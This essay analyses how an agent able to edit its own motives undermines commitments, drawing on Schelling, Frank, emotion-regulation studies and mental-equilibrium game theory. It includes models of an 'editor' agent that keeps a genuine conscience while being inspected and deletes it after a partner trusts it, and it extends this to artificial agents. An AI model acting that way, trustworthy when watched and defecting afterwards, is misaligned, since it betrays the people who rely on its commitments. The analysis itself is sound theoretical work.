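# Self-editing of motivation and the reliability of commitments

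## The commitment problem, and what self-editing does to it

An agent self-edits its motivation when it deliberately changes its own motivational states. These are internal states, such as guilt, anger or a goal, that make the agent more likely to act in a certain way. People do this to a modest degree, for example by calming themselves before a difficult meeting. Artificial agents may come to do it far more thoroughly.

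Feelings support many commitments. Someone who would feel wretched after breaking a promise has a reason to keep it even when nobody could punish them, and a bad-tempered person can make threats that would not be credible from a calm person. An agent that could switch off its guilt or anger by self-editing would lose that support, perhaps just when it was needed.

### A promise and a threat

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain by binding itself now to an act that it will later have reason not to do. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gave the classic account, arguing that power over an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a negotiator remains free to give way, the other side may simply wait for him to do so. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw this idea at work continually during five years in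 foreign-aid work and military negotiations.

Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Once free, however, the prisoner would have every reason to talk. Both can foresee this, so the kidnapper can't trust the oath and keeps the prisoner, although both would prefer the bargain. The prisoner lacks a commitment device, which is anything that penalizes or prevents going back on a planned act. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed over or, if he has nothing to confess, do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. He also observes that a company needs the legal "right" to be sued in order to borrow money, since few would lend to a company they couldn't force to repay.

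Suppose a union threatens an expensive strike unless the employer raises wages by a few cents. The strike would cost the members more than the raise is worth, so they have no incentive to call it before or after the employer refuses. But they do have an incentive to bind themselves to striking, because an employer who believes the threat will pay, and then there is no strike. Schelling lists several ways to do this, including staking a reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. He also mentions a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to oneself. People can fake this desire, but he thought the option was "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

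The economist Robert Frank later built a theory of the emotions around feelings of this kind. In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) states the condition on which any such theory depends, which is that a passion can guarantee a promise or a threat only if the person who feels it does not control it. He compares anger to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is supposed to deter an attack because nobody can stop it once it has started. On his account, romantic love reassures a partner because it is an emotion that the lover "did not decide to have, and so cannot decide not to have".

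Schelling noticed that a commitment is weak if someone can release the person who made it. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. A seller who sees the bet should accept $16,000. But the seller can also offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and if the third party accepts, the buyer is no longer committed. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach. An agent that can edit its own motives is worse placed than this buyer, because it can release itself and will want to when the time comes to keep the commitment.

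### Stability and credibility

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, call a commitment subjective when emotions and values sustain it, and objective when the agent has arranged to face outside penalties for backing out. Merely resolving to save for retirement is a subjective commitment, while putting the money into an account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal is an objective one.

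They think subjective commitments can be strong, and cite hunger strikers who fast to death. But they think other people have two reasons to distrust such commitments. First, the feeling behind a commitment may change between the promise and the act, since people fall out of love and lose faith in causes. Second, nobody else can observe the feeling directly, so it is easy to lie about.

These two reasons correspond to two questions that are easily confused. The first is about stability, or whether the agent will still want to keep the commitment when the time comes. The second is about credibility, or whether others have good reason to expect that it will. The philosopher Fileva observes that Schelling was mainly asking about credibility. A commitment can have either property without the other. For example, people may doubt a faithful lover, or trust a spy completely for years.

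*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of credibility. Pairs of players bargained online over one dollar. One player proposed a split, and the other could accept it or destroy the whole sum. Before the offer, the second player, who was in fact an actress, sent a demand with a short video of her face looking either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70 percent, a threat that people might well doubt, proposers offered more to the angry face. When she demanded 50 percent, which people often insist on anyway, her expression made no difference. Anger thus made a threat more credible when it would otherwise have been doubted. The actress had no real grievance, though, so the result shows what observers believe, not whether angry people carry out their threats.

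In another of their experiments, players talked before a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Those who smiled more cooperated more, but their partners were not reliably more willing to cooperate in return.

Self-editing can undermine stability because the agent may remove the guilt or anger between giving its word and acting on it. It can also undermine credibility, because others who know the agent can edit itself will allow for that, whether or not it ever would. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, since carrying out the threat would now only hurt them both. The target of a failed threat would therefore want the threatener to calm down, and may well help, whereas the victim of a broken promise would want the promiser to go on feeling guilty.

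Fessler and Quintelier argue that emotions should not be called commitment devices, because doing so would require splitting a person into a strategist and someone who feels things, and treating the second's feelings as penalties for the first. This objection is fair for people who simply have their emotions, but somewhat weaker for an agent that can inspect a feeling, work out what it would lose by keeping it, and decide whether to keep it.

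### How far people can edit their emotions

The ordinary human form of self-editing is emotion regulation. In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, the psychologist James Gross (1998) uses the term for whatever people do to change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are, and how they express them, including habits that run without conscious intention. Self-editing covers only deliberate changes, but it also includes changes to goals and other motives, and it applies to agents that are not human.

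Gross sorts the methods by the point at which they act on an emotion as it unfolds. *Latent Structure and Profiles of Emotion Regulation* (2025) still counts his model among the most widely used in the field. There are five such points, which Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, illustrates largely through a student with an exam the next day:

1. Choosing a situation: she has dinner with a friend who always makes her laugh, and skips the study session with other nervous students.
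2. Changing it: when the friend asks whether she is ready, she makes clear that she would rather talk about something else.
3. Directing attention: if a conversation turns upsetting, she counts the ceiling tiles.
4. Reinterpreting: she reminds herself that it is only a test and no measure of her worth. Psychologists call this reappraisal.
5. Controlling the response: having failed the exam, she hides her embarrassment. Drugs that slow a racing heart also belong here.

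The later methods can leave the motive unchanged. Gross showed people a film of an arm amputation and asked some of them to think about it in a way that would make them feel nothing, and others to hide their reactions. Both groups showed less disgust than people who simply watched, but only the first group felt less disgust. The second group showed more bodily signs of stress. Guilt that a person hides in this way still motivates them as strongly as before.

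Even methods that change a feeling seldom remove it. In *Estimating individual subjective values of emotion regulation strategies*, Scheffel, Zerna and colleagues (2023) had 120 people look at unpleasant pictures and rate their arousal on a slider. Arousal averaged 188 when they just looked, and between 158 and 169 when they distracted themselves, took the view of a detached observer or kept a straight face. Neutral pictures scored 27, so regulation closed less than a fifth of the gap. Ratings of effort rose from 49 to between 158 and 209. *Weathering the storm of emotions* (2023) reports better results for reappraisal. Negative feeling fell from 4.74 to 2.72 when people reinterpreted the pictures and to 3.07 when they distanced themselves. Neutral pictures scored 1.16, so each method closed roughly half the gap.

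The effort matters because people try to avoid it. When Scheffel and colleagues let participants pick a method to use again, 45 percent said they had picked the easiest and 24 percent the most effective. In their review *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation*, Scheffel and Gärtner (2025) conclude that effort can enter at every stage, from noticing that an emotion needs attention to deciding when to stop, and that heavy demands make failure more likely. They add that the effort required is not fixed, because practice can make a method nearly automatic. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks such as looking at pictures, and regulating guilt towards someone who trusted you may be different. Still, the evidence suggests that people have only partial control over their emotions and that exercising it takes effort.

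### A promise game

A small game shows how the power to self-edit can affect the agent that has it. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the structure is close to a game in Schelling's essay in which both players prefer cooperation and each can gain by cheating. Here only one of them can cheat. An agent promises to cooperate, and a partner decides whether to trust it. If the partner does, the agent keeps or breaks the promise. The two meet only once, and neither a court nor concern for reputation enforces the promise. The table gives material payoffs, which are what each player gains or loses, leaving feelings aside.

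| What happens | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| The partner does not trust | 5 | 5 |
| The partner trusts, and the agent keeps the promise | 10 | 10 |
| The partner trusts, and the agent breaks the promise | 16 | 0 |

An agent without feelings breaks the promise because it gets 16 by breaking it and only 10 by keeping it. The partner foresees this and declines to trust, since trusting would leave the partner with 0 instead of 5. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 10.

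Now suppose the agent would feel guilt if it broke the promise, and that this guilt would lower its payoff by G. Breaking the promise is then worth 16 − G and keeping it is worth 10, so the agent keeps it when G exceeds 6. If G is 10 and the partner knows this, the partner trusts the agent and each gets 10. Because the agent keeps the promise, it never feels the guilt, and it gets 5 more than it would if it were incapable of guilt.

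Next, give the agent the power to remove its guilt at an edit cost c, which stands for whatever it loses in effort, time or other goods by making the change. An agent that wants to break the promise can either suffer the guilt or pay to be rid of it, and will choose the cheaper. Breaking is now worth 16 − min(G, c), and the agent keeps the promise only when

min(G, c) > 6.

With G = 10 and c = 1, breaking the promise is worth 15. The partner foresees the betrayal and refuses to trust, so each gets 5. The agent would have got 10 without the power to edit, so the power leaves the agent 5 worse off even though the agent never uses it. A stronger conscience would not help, because as long as c stays at 1, guilt of 1,000 protects the promise no better than guilt of 10.

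The calculation applies when the partner knows both G and c. If he has to guess, a commitment's credibility may not match its stability. If he thinks the agent will keep its word with probability p, he expects 10p from trusting it, so he trusts it when p is above one half. An agent with G = 10 and an edit cost of 20 would keep its promise, but if the partner puts the chance below one half, both get 5. If the partner wrongly believes that an agent with an edit cost of 1 cannot edit itself, the agent gets 15 and the partner gets nothing.

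The result also changes if an edit removes only a share r of the guilt. An agent that edits and then breaks its promise loses c + (1 − r)G, which stays above 6 when G = 10, c = 1 and r is below one half. An agent that can remove only a fifth of its guilt therefore keeps its promise, and the partner can safely trust it. We can't estimate r for guilt from ratings of unpleasant pictures, but such limits may partly explain why ordinary promises survive ordinary emotion regulation.

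All of this assumes that the agent judges the edit by material payoff. Such an agent treats guilt only as a drawback, to be avoided if that is easy enough. Many people do not see their guilt this way. Someone who feels guilty at the thought of cheating a friend usually cares what happens to the friend, and removing the guilt would not reduce the friend's loss.

Suppose the agent counts each unit of the partner's payoff as worth w units of its own. Keeping the promise is then worth 10 + 10w to it, while editing away the guilt and breaking the promise is worth 15. If w is above one half, the agent prefers to keep the promise and has no use for the edit, even though the edit is easy to make. The agent might also be able to edit away its concern for the partner, but if it judges the expected results of that edit by its current values, it has no reason to make it, because the edit would lead to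 an outcome it now ranks lower.

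## Robert Frank's agent that chooses its own conscience

The agent in the promise game has a capacity for guilt from the start, and would like to lose it once its partner has trusted it. Robert Frank (1987) asked in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* whether a purely self-interested agent that could choose its own tastes would want a conscience in the first place. A utility function describes what an agent wants and how much. Economists usually take it as given and ask which actions best satisfy it, but Frank asked which tastes leave their owner materially better off.

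Frank argued that a conscience can benefit its owner if other people can tell that it is there. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but when people need to be trusted, there can be "great advantage in being known to be a blusher". The argument concerns one-time dealings in which nobody can punish a cheat, so neither the law nor concern for future business explains why anyone behaves well.

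### Honest and dishonest types

The model has two types of people. Honest people never cheat a partner, even when they could get away with it, and dishonest people always cheat. In *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, 鵜野 (2021) works through a joint venture with the following material payoffs.

| Your type | With an honest partner | With a dishonest partner |
|---|---|---|
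| Honest | 3 | 1 |
| Dishonest | 4 | 2 |

Cheating earns you one more unit, whoever your partner is. People can also choose a more limited venture that requires no trust and earns each of them 2 units.

If everyone could see everyone else's type, honest people would deal only with each other and earn 3, while dishonest people would be left with 2. If nobody could see anything, the dishonest would do better. Frank was interested in the cases in between, where a conscience shows itself imperfectly in the face, the voice or a blush. In the worked case each person gives off a signal that others can score. Honest people average 3 and dishonest people average 2, but chance can move anyone up to two points either way. A score above 4 therefore has to come from an honest person and a score below 1 from a dishonest one. Between those values an observer can only estimate. If h is the share of honest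 people in the population, the probability that someone with signal S is honest is

P = h·f<sub>H</sub>(S) / [h·f<sub>H</sub>(S) + (1 − h)·f<sub>D</sub>(S)],

where f<sub>H</sub>(S) and f<sub>D</sub>(S) measure how common that signal is among honest and dishonest people.

An honest person who enters the joint venture expects 3P + 1(1 − P), which beats the safe payoff of 2 when P is above one half. Looking closely at a partner takes effort, and if that effort reduces the payoff by 0.25, P has to be above 0.625 for the venture to beat the safe payoff. Since everyone wants the most trustworthy-looking partner available, people end up paired with others whose signals are about as good as their own.

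Suppose first that honest people are very rare. Only those with signals above 4, about 14 percent of them, can be sure of each other. They pay the 0.25, find one another and earn 2.75, while everybody else settles for 2. Honest people then average about 2.11 and dishonest people 2, so honesty spreads. (Frank's model treats higher material payoffs as leading a type to multiply, as in natural selection.)

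Now suppose nearly everyone is honest. Once more than 87.5 percent of people are honest, trusting a partner yields a higher payoff than inspecting one, so nobody inspects. A rare cheat then earns almost 4 while honest people earn almost 3, so cheating spreads.

The population must therefore settle in the middle. In Frank's model, honest people do slightly better when they make up 48 percent of the population, and dishonest people do slightly better when the honest share is 62.5 percent, so the balance lies between those two shares. The balance would come at a lower honest share if scrutiny were free, because the cost of scrutiny makes honest people choosier, and the marginal partners they turn away are disproportionately cheats.

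The answer to Frank's question therefore depends on how many people are already honest. At the balance point both types earn the same, between 2.2 and 2.3, so a self-interested agent would not care which type it was. It would choose a conscience only if honest people were scarcer than they are at that point. Still, both types earn more there than they would in a population of cheats, where everyone gets 2.

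Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, develops the theory further. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* calls its role in the scientific debate surprisingly modest, and argues that the need for commitment can explain why humans evolved a moral sense when other animals that live in similar groups and interact as often did not.

### Anger and affection

The theory covers threats as well as promises. Pahman's *Self-Interest and Moral Contexts* (2016) describes one of Frank's examples. Someone steals a briefcase worth $200, and suing would cost the owner $300 in earnings for a day spent in court. An owner who only counted the money would not sue, and a thief who knew this could take the briefcase safely. An owner who would be angry enough to sue anyway, and who looks like that sort of person, probably keeps the briefcase and never has to go to court.

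If suing recovered the full $200, it would still leave the owner $100 worse off than doing nothing. If the owner can calm down at an edit cost of c dollars, the threat to sue holds only when both the anger and c are worth more than $100. This is the condition from the promise game with different numbers.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar proposal in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, circulated in 1984 and published in 1987. *Predictable and predictive emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) credits both men with the idea that others can predict a person's likely behavior from their emotions because emotions work as commitment devices. Affection can guarantee a promise because someone who cares about a friend loses something by cheating them, and anger can guarantee a threat because an angry person may want to retaliate even at a loss.

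Anger is probably a harder case than affection. A partner can see affection before the deal, but the anger that matters comes only after the wrong, so the other side has to predict it. If the threat doesn't deter them, the angry person also suffers the losses of carrying it out. Friedman and Singh (2009) show that a taste for vengeance can make everyone much better off, but that its survival is harder to explain when others cannot know in advance how vengeful someone is and when people sometimes make mistakes.

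According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank thought emotions also help people resist temptation. People tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Cheating brings money now and damages reputation later, so even someone who would profit from honesty in the long run may cheat. Guilt helps because it makes cheating unpleasant at once. Frank accepted that better foresight would also solve the problem, but thought evolution had produced the emotional solution instead. This benefit also depends on the agent keeping its guilt. An impatient agent that could edit its own motivations would be most inclined to remove its guilt when tempted.

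### What editing takes away

In Frank's account, a feeling can make commitments credible only if its owner can't easily remove it, other people can see it, and those who lack it find it hard to fake. Self-editing obviously threatens the first condition, but its effect on the other two is less clear.

We can find out by adding a third type, the editor, to the model. An editor has a real conscience while a prospective partner is looking, so its blushes and tone of voice match an honest person's. Once the partner has agreed to the joint venture, the editor removes the conscience, which reduces its payoff by c, and cheats. Before subtracting c, it gets 4 where an honest person would get 3, and 2 where an honest person would get 1. As long as c is below 1, editors do better than honest people in every deal that needs trust.

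Editors would therefore gradually replace honest people. As they did, a good signal would become a less reliable predictor of behavior, and people would turn to the limited venture. In the end everyone, including the editors, would earn 2, the same as if nobody had ever had a conscience. But if c is above 1, an editor gains nothing by editing and behaves exactly like an honest person.

In this example the partner can still see the editor's feeling clearly, and is right to think that the editor has a conscience. But the partner needs to know whether the editor will still have that conscience when the time comes to act. The blush is no longer strong evidence of that, because a present feeling is a good guide to future conduct only if the feeling lasts.

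The difficulty of faking a feeling also no longer gives partners much protection. Frank's argument relies on cheats being unable to convincingly show a feeling they don't have. An editor doesn't need to fake the feeling, since it can have it for as long as the inspection lasts. Better lie detection would catch ordinary cheats but not editors. To catch an editor, a partner would need to know how hard it is for the agent to edit itself, or keep watching until the agent had acted.

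Frank's imaginary agent chooses its utility function once and then has to live with it. An agent that could give itself a conscience but not remove it would be in the same position, and others might reasonably trust it. They would have less reason to if the agent could choose again after its partner had committed. So the power to edit motives can create or destroy commitments, depending on when the agent can use it.

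Critics had already raised a version of the problem for ordinary human emotions. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that difficulty alone won't keep cheats from signalling honesty, because a mutation that let them signal as easily as honest people do would spread. They think a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers could still leave a lot of cooperation and only occasional exploitation. That seems plausible when faking improves slowly over generations, but it is less reassuring about an agent that can turn dishonest in the middle of a deal.

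### Can people see who will cooperate?

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can predict each other's choices. They put 99 people into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player got $3 for defecting on a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The players could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

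The design is useful because it gave would-be defectors a reason to hide their intentions. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more studies of the same kind. In the first, 60 people made 168 predictions and did no better than chance. The researchers wondered whether small differences in method explained this, so they followed the original more closely in the second study, which had 84 people. The third had 158. They then combined all three with the original experiment and two earlier replications by other teams. Across the six studies, 702 participants made 1,368 predictions, and the combined analysis confirmed that they did better than chance.

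These results support Frank, with some reservations. A minority of the participants in the later studies probably knew each other already. Sparks and colleagues also suspect that when students at the same university talk face to face for several minutes, a supposedly one-off encounter can feel as though it might have consequences. In the third study, the players did learn one another's decisions. So even if the predictions were right, some of the cooperation may have come from concern for reputation rather than from conscience. The players also made their choices in the same session as they talked, and a feeling that lasted that long may not last until a loan falls due.

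Manson and colleagues got a different result when they did not announce the game in advance. They had 105 students, who believed the study was about small talk, talk for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. Each student then received $3 for each partner and chose whether to keep it or cooperate by passing it on, in which case the experimenters doubled it. Students cooperated 66 percent of the time. They earned a dollar for each correct guess about a partner's choice, but they could not tell who had defected on them.

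Other people watched videos of the conversations and guessed too. Only viewers who had not known about the game beforehand came close to beating chance, and they were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex. The researchers also counted how often the students crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or faces. An earlier experiment had linked this set of gestures to selfish choices, but in this one it predicted neither what the students did nor what others expected of them.

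One explanation is that in the first kind of experiment people were detecting lies. They heard a partner promise to cooperate and judged whether the partner meant it. A few partners admitted they would defect, but the economist Jeannette Brosig found that predictions were still accurate without those cases. In the small-talk experiment nobody had promised anything, so there was no false promise to detect.

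This is somewhat reassuring for commitments, because a person deciding whether to rely on a promise hears the promise. It is worse for Frank's model, in which honest types look different from dishonest ones in general. But the evidence on general signs is mixed. Manson and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with unannounced games. In one, strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online. In the other, only participants with high general trust predicted accurately.

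Conversation may also change how people behave. In *Small Talk as a Contracting Device* (Cashman, Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt, 2023), pairs held three-minute video calls with no agenda and no knowledge of the games to come. The calls led to more investment and less stealing in a game where one player could take the proceeds of the other's investment. So someone who correctly expects cooperation after a friendly talk may have noticed that the talk went well, rather than that the partner has a reliable conscience. The partner's goodwill may also fade later. Frank's model treats people's types as fixed, so it leaves out these changes.

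### Faking the signs

The experiments on facial expressions give mixed evidence on how hard faking is. In the game where players talked before choosing, Reed and DeScioli distinguished smiles that involve the muscle around the eyes from smiles that don't. Psychologists often regard the first kind as a mark of real feeling, but people who showed more of either kind were more likely to cooperate. This fits the idea that smiles carry information, but it fits less well with the idea that they do so because they are hard to produce on purpose. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect the more contrived smiles to be a poor guide to who will cooperate.

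Their bargaining experiment is the closest thing here to a test of faked anger. An actress who had trained to produce an angry face drew larger offers with it, so a skilled person can gain by producing anger deliberately. But the experimenters did not set out to compare real with faked anger. The experiment also doesn't show how an untrained person would do, or whether, in a longer conversation, the same face would convince someone who had reason to be suspicious.

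Schniter and Sheremeta think that emotional displays are mostly involuntary and that strong expressiveness is difficult to imitate. Collins is less sure, and points to psychopaths who seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may be rare because people eventually find them out, so a cheat who succeeds once loses later opportunities. If so, reputation would explain much of what Frank attributes to visible emotion.

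Promises and apologies can work even when little about them is hard to fake. Schniter and Sheremeta used a game in which one player could invest money with another, who had promised a return but did not have to pay it. After the first round, the players learned that there would be a second, and those who had taken the investments could send a message before it began. The emotions that players reported after the first round predicted who would apologize and who would trust again. The researchers argue that words can remain informative even though they are easy to send, because people who use them to deceive may later lose more through punishment or exclusion than they gained.

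A penalty of that kind does not depend on the liar's feelings. An agent that deleted its guilt would still lose future partners if they found out what it had done and could recognize it when they met again. Self-editing does the most harm to commitments in one-time, unobserved dealings, where Frank thought conscience was needed.

### Is the underlying game coherent?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, accept that Frank found something real but think his model of it is confused. They read him as relying on "constrained maximization", an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier. A constrained maximizer pursues its own interests but cooperates with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them. Ross and Dumouchel agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had argued that constrained maximization makes no mathematical sense.

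The difficulty is what the payoffs mean. In standard game theory, a payoff already includes everything the player cares about. If a player in an apparent prisoner's dilemma prefers to cooperate, because of guilt or for any other reason, we have written down the wrong payoffs and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are right, the player prefers to defect, and it is a contradiction to say that a rational player would cooperate.

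Suppose that anyone who cheats a cooperative partner feels guilt that lowers their payoff in the table above by 2. Cheating such a partner now yields 2 instead of 4, so cooperating, which yields 3, is better. Against a partner who cheats, cheating is still better, because it yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. This is called an assurance game, because each player needs only assurance that the other will cooperate.

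Ross and Dumouchel think emotions can act as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. They argue that emotions are social signals whose meaning comes from culturally evolved conventions, and they reject the ordinary view, which they say Frank shares, that emotions are states inside a person. On their account, an angry or friendly display helps people settle which game they will play. This view more easily explains the finding that unfelt smiles are also associated with cooperation, since a conventional signal can mean something even if the person giving it feels very little.

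Frank has a fairly good answer to the charge of incoherence, at least for the version of his model described here. The figures in the table are material payoffs, which determine which type spreads but do not represent what an honest person wants. Honest people prefer not to cheat and act on that preference, so nobody in the model chooses against their own preferences. Frank also does not rely only on the formal model. *Introducing Moral Emotions into Models of Rational Choice* (Frank, 2012) cites evidence that moral emotions help people cooperate in social dilemmas, and that evidence would need explaining whether or not one accepts constrained maximization.

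This answer works because an honest person's preferences don't change. The objection is stronger against an agent that chooses its conscience for material gain and can revise the choice whenever it likes. Such an agent has a reason to acquire guilt before its partner decides and remove it afterwards. If we still say that it will keep its conscience and cooperate, we have to explain why. A high enough edit cost or concern for the partner would explain it, but the conscience's past usefulness would not.

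The problem remains if we call the situation an assurance game, because in the example only guilt makes it one. If removing the guilt lowers a player's payoff by less than 1, cheating a cooperative partner is again worth more than 3, and the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The problem doesn't arise when the material payoffs already form an assurance game. For example, two people lifting a heavy table both want to lift if the other does, and neither gains by letting go. A reassuring look can help them start together, whether or not either of them could edit away the feeling behind it.

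## A game in which each player picks an emotion

An agent that takes on guilt before its partner decides, and drops it afterwards, makes two choices about its own feelings. *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions* (Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado, 2017) analyzes the first choice alone. Each player in the model cares only about material payoff, but selects a "mental state" before the game and then acts on it. A mental state here is a utility function, so a player can select guilt, spite, pride or any other ranking of the possible outcomes.

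They offer two explanations for how emotions are selected. Evolution may have favored emotions that were beneficial in certain kinds of situation, or people may select their own emotions, with or without full awareness. Suppose an airline cancels your flight and tells you to come back tomorrow. If the other passengers leave quietly, you will probably do the same. But if an acquaintance tells you that he got a seat on another flight by being very assertive, you will probably become angry, and the anger will be real. Meshulam, Winter and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in the laboratory in *Rational emotions*.

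### The two conditions

A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing their own action while the other's stayed the same. Write U<sub>i</sub> for the material payoff of player i, and u<sub>i</sub> for the mental state that player selects. A pair of actions s is a mental equilibrium if some pair of mental states u meets two conditions:

1. Given the selected states, s is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, s ∈ NE(u).
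2. No player could do better materially by selecting another state. That is, there is no player i, state u′<sub>i</sub> and pair of actions s′ ∈ NE(u′<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>−i</sub>) with U<sub>i</sub>(s′) > U<sub>i</sub>(s), where u<sub>−i</sub> is the other player's state.

Players pick their emotions based on material payoff, then act according to the emotions they picked. If one player picks a different emotion, the other keeps theirs but knows about the change and may act differently because of it.

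Winter and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma. Call the players Ann and Ben, with Ann's material payoff first.

| | Ben defects | Ben cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Ann defects | 1, 1 | 5, −4 |
| Ann cooperates | −4, 5 | 4, 4 |

If both players act on material payoff, both defect, since defecting yields 5 rather than 4 when the other cooperates, and 1 rather than −4 when the other defects. Each player can instead pick an emotion that assigns −10 to any outcome in which one cooperates and the other defects, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If both do this, they play as if the payoffs were those in the table below.

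| | Ben defects | Ben cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Ann defects | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Ann cooperates | −10, −10 | 4, 4 |

Mutual cooperation meets the first condition, because a player who switched to defecting would go from 4 to −10. It also meets the second, because Ann could not get more than 4 in material terms by selecting another state. She would get more, 5, only if she defected and Ben cooperated. She could select a state in which she would enjoy that, but Ben would know, and in his state he would get 1 from defecting too and −10 from letting her cheat him, so he would defect. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

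The second table shows an assurance game, like the one guilt created in Frank's example. Here the players have turned the dilemma into this game on purpose, and neither wants to turn it back.

Mutual defection is a mental equilibrium too. Winter and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, a pair of actions is a mental equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. Ann and Ben can each guarantee 1 by defecting, so this condition excludes only the outcomes in which one cheats the other, leaving the victim with −4. The theory therefore allows cooperation but doesn't predict it unless the players can coordinate their feelings, because a pair stuck at 1 each would then switch mental states together.

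### Why the feeling has to be reciprocal

Not all pleasant emotions support mutual cooperation. The paper shows that, leaving aside players who are indifferent between outcomes, each player must be in a state where they prefer cooperating with a cooperator to cheating them, and prefer defecting against a defector to being the only one who cooperates.

The second, less obvious requirement is that Ben must be willing to retaliate, because this gives Ann a reason to have a conscience. If he were so kind that he would go on cooperating with someone who defected, Ann would do best to select a state in which she likes to cheat, and she would get 5.

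Altruism can fail for this reason. The paper's second example is the same game, except that a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −4. If each player values a unit of the other's payoff at w units of their own, a short calculation gives the values of w that meet each requirement.

| | Lone cooperator gets −4 | Lone cooperator gets 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator if w is | above 1/8 | above 1/4 |
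| Defects against a defector if w is | below 5/4 | below 1/4 |

In the second game, no value of w meets both requirements. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 4 whatever Ben does, so an altruist who would cooperate with a cooperator would also cooperate with a defector. In the first game, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 8, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 5 and raises the other player's by 4. A moderate altruist therefore cooperates only with cooperators, as a reciprocator would.

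Winter and colleagues prove that reciprocal feelings can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, while altruism can do so only in some. They show that a dislike of inequality also fails in some cases, using a lopsided game in which one player can both earn more and make the payoffs equal by cheating. In their introduction, they overstate the result by saying it rules out altruism as the source of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Altruism with a w of one half sustains cooperation in their first example.

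In the promise game, concern for the partner was enough because only the agent could cheat, so the partner could not exploit the agent's kindness.

Feelings about groups need a similar condition. Suppose n people can each pay into a fund, which is multiplied by k and shared equally among everyone. Using a definition slightly amended for larger groups, the paper finds that either nobody contributes or at least n/k people do. If there are ten people and the fund is doubled, at least five must contribute if anyone does. The contributors' feelings make each of them willing to pay only if the other contributors pay too.

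The model also covers threats. In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes how to divide a sum, and Ben can accept or leave them both with nothing. If Ben cares only about money, he takes any offer, so his threat to refuse a small one is not credible. If he picks a sense of pride that would make him refuse less than half, and Ann knows it, she offers half. The paper shows that suitable emotions can support any division, and that those emotions matter only in determining which divisions each player would find unacceptable.

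In *Mental Equilibrium and Rational Emotions*, an earlier draft of the paper, Winter, Garcia-Jurado and Mendez-Naya (2012) note that mental states cost the players nothing, unlike delegates they might hire to play for them. In the promise game, trust was impossible unless the edit cost exceeded 6. Here, Ann and Ben can cooperate even though they can choose any feelings at no cost, because they choose before anyone has relied on those feelings, and each can see what the other chooses.

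### If the other player cannot see the choice

Cooperation fails if the players can't see each other's states. Winter and colleagues point out that if players choose their states and actions at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's state, the mental equilibria are just the ordinary Nash equilibria. Suppose Ben expects Ann to be reciprocal and cooperates. Ann can choose to be selfish instead and defect, and because Ben doesn't notice the change, he still cooperates and she gets 5. Ben can do the same to Ann, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

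Hidden feelings weaken threats less. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so Ben loses nothing by being proud as long as Ann makes a good offer, and he has no reason to secretly choose a milder emotion beforehand. An equal split is already a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, because Ann believes Ben would refuse anything less. The remaining question is whether Ben would actually refuse a low offer once Ann had made it.

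People usually see each other's feelings imperfectly. The paper's model of this draws on the British television game *Split or Steal*, in which two contestants talk for 30 seconds and then secretly choose whether to share a jackpot or try to take it all. Kalay and colleagues found in 2003 that contestants' choices in the American version were strongly correlated. To explain how talk could produce this correlation, the model uses the first prisoner's dilemma again, with only two states. A selfish player always defects. A reciprocal player cooperates if the other seems reciprocal, and reads the other's state correctly with probability p. Ann's expected material payoffs are as follows.

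| | Ben is selfish | Ben is reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is selfish | 1 | 5 − 4p |
| Ann is reciprocal | 5p − 4 | 4p² − p + 1 |

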